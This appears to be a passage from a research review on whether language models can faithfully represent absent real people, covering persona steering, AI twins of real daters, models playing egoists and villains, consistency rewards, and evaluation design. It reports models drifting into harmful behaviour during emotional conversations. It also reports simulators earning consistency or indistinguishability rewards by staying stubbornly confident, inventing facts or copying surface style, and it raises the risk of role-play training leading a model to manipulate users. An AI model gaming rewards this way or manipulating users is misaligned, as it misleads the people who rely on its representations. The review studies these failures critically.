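Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar idea to whole roles. They recorded activations while three open models played up to 275 roles, including a lawyer, a bard and a ghost, and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction that measures how close a model is to its default. Pushing a model slightly away from the assistant made it more likely to take on a role fully, and pushing it further often produced a mystical, theatrical voice.

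A small amount of steering might stop a model from sounding like an assistant when it speaks for Mara, but it would not make the model resemble Mara in particular. Emotional conversations also moved models away from the assistant role without any steering, sometimes into harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues reduced this by keeping the models' activations within a normal range, but the same limit could make a model worse at playing somebody else.

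### Twins who meet strangers

Most of these experiments used invented characters, but *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested training and steering on AI twins of 710 real people. Each person had talked to strangers in recorded video calls and afterwards rated, from 1 to 7, how much they liked them. The researchers held back one call for each of 355 pairs. They built each twin from that person's other calls, using a card with personal details, personality scores and excerpts of their speech.

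The twins of each pair then had simulated first conversations. A model read the conversations and predicted how much the two people would like each other, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the real ratings. In addition to the card, they tried an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights shared by all the twins and trained on the participants' own speech, and a steering vector made for each person.

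| Twin | Correlation, first round | Correlation, second round | Second-round conversations with a repeated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card only | 0.231 | 0.277 | 6% |
| Card and shared adapter | 0.206 | 0.129 | 74% |
| Card and personal steering | 0.133 | 0.004 | 38% |
| Card and both | 0.154 | 0.094 | 69% |

Neither addition helped. In the first round, which the researchers had planned in advance, the difference between using both and using the card alone could have been chance. In the exploratory second round, which used longer conversations and retrained vectors, the results were clearly worse. The same model scored 0.321 when it read the real conversations, so the plain twins had done rather well.

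The adapter and steering seem to have made the conversations worse, since the twins repeated whole sentences and the real people never did. In the first round, only 0.4% of the steering vectors' strength was specific to the individual. Even after retraining, a person's own vector predicted their speech no better than using no vector. These two common techniques did not produce a better imitation of someone's voice, though such an imitation might still be useful.

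The twins were also poor at judging conversations on their owners' behalf. Even after reading the real calls, they identified which of two people had liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, close to chance. When a twin was given its owner's ratings of earlier partners, its own ratings stayed close to their average.

A small statistical model did help. The researchers trained it on 574 other real calls to combine a twin's answers about the conversation with its owner's questionnaire and past ratings. It raised the correlation by 0.059 over using the questionnaires and past ratings alone, though the true gain could be close to zero. The model learned from people's actual judgments of each other, which none of the consistency rewards use.

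A pilot on negotiations had discouraging results for anyone who wants a twin to bargain. A model's predictions of how much people liked each other after negotiating had a correlation of 0.523 when it read the real negotiations, but 0.159 when it read the twins' versions. A simple formula based on information from before the negotiation did better than the predictions from the twins' versions, at 0.227.

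### Playing people the model disapproves of

A role can also conflict with the values a developer has trained into a model. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading models of the time played 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. AI raters deducted points whenever a model said or did something out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good people. It dropped most at the next level, to 2.71 for egoists, and was 2.62 for villains.

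In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers trade insults and physical threats when they were supposed to outwit each other. Letting models reason before they answered did not help. Yi and colleagues plausibly blame safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because characters labelled loyal lost at least as many points as those labelled manipulative.

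The result for egoists is more relevant here than the one for villains, because a model speaking for a real person rarely has to play a villain, but people in disputes often want things for themselves. Three of the night workers want to keep fixed nights for the extra pay, and a model that plays self-interest badly might have them talk about teamwork instead. If Mara wants the lodger out, the model might give her a kinder motive than she has, or turn her into a bully. Either would misrepresent her, and Daniel might dismiss her more easily if she sounded like a bully.

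Developers could add more examples of selfish and unpopular people to the training data. They would then have to check that a model trained to portray manipulation did not start manipulating users.

### A confident, stable and wrong Mara

Suppose a developer summarises Mara's emails in a profile and writes that she would never sell the house, though she didn't go that far in the emails. The developer then trains two simulated Maras and has each one talk with Daniel for ten turns. Daniel mentions the rot just before the sixth reply. The stubborn Mara refuses to sell in all ten replies. The responsive Mara refuses in the first five, then says in the last five that she might sell once they have talked it over.

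When the real Mara comes ashore, the developer asks her the same questions in the same order before showing her either version, and she answers as the responsive Mara did.

| Score | Stubborn Mara | Responsive Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line consistency | 10/10 = 1.00 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Line-to-line consistency | 9/9 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Match with the real Mara | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

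Training on either consistency score would favour the stubborn Mara and reward her confidence. If she added that she had already turned down an offer from the neighbours, the judge could mark this as consistent because nothing in the profile contradicts it.

The developer could mix the two goals by giving Mara's own answers a weight of w:

reward = w × match with Mara + (1 − w) × prompt-to-line consistency

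The stubborn Mara then earns 1 − 0.5w and the responsive Mara earns 0.5 + 0.5w, so the responsive one earns more only if the real Mara's answers count for more than half of the reward (w > 0.5). But nobody has those answers during training, and if the developer could reach the real Mara to ask for them, Daniel could ask her too.

Answers from other people are easier to get, but training on them can fail too. This training made the model from Peng's group worse at telling people apart, and Ahn and colleagues found a larger loss in a second model. The variation that the second model recovered that was specific to one person and one question fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points of the variance. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding a simulator for being indistinguishable from the real user. That at least ties the reward to a real person, but a simulator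 might earn much of it by copying Mara's spelling and favourite jokes.

### What an evaluation would need

For a useful test, researchers could recruit, say, 200 pairs of siblings, housemates or colleagues who have a real disagreement. One person in each pair would play the absent party, agree to the use of their messages, and privately record what they want, why, and what would change their mind. The other would give the messages to a model and ask it to speak for the absent person.

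Researchers would first compare the model's claims with the answers recorded beforehand. The absent person would then read the transcript and mark each claim about them as true or false. They should not penalize an argument just because they hadn't thought of it. They could also say whether they would have accepted the speech without correction.

Ye and colleagues recommend swapping in another person's information as a control, and this would work well here. If the model does almost as well with a stranger's messages, it has been representing the average person.

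A separate test should check whether the model invents facts about the person it represents. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses fictional users with 15 attributes, such as a job, a pet and a living situation, and reveals only three facts about each. Some users don't fit the stereotype for their job. An evaluation of representatives could copy this design and deduct a point whenever the model states a hidden attribute as fact. It should do so even when the guess is right, because Daniel could not tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

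Each case should also come in several versions. The requester might ask neutrally, add that his sister has always been sentimental, or say he is sure she would be fine with the price. None of this is evidence about what she wants, so the model's account of her position should stay the same. Another version should introduce a fact that she had said would change her mind, and the model should then change its account. Without that version, a model that never changes its account would pass.

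The conversations need to be long enough to show whether the model drifts from the role, and judges should score what the model raises unprompted as well as its answers to direct questions. At some point the requester should ask for the model's own opinion, to check whether it can leave the role and return to it.

Researchers should report the score for each requirement separately. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated users with a reward made of several parts, warns that a high total does not guarantee that a conversation meets every requirement. A model that invents the absent person's consent should fail that case, even if the rest of what it says is good.

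Patients who never recover cannot judge how well a model represented them, so researchers would have to ask people who know them. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers similarly assessed a simulated person with Down syndrome. They found the facts accurate but recognised the persona's constant cheerfulness as a stereotype, which a fact-checker would have missed. But relatives are wrong about patients' treatment wishes roughly a third of the time, so their approval is weaker evidence than the patient's own.
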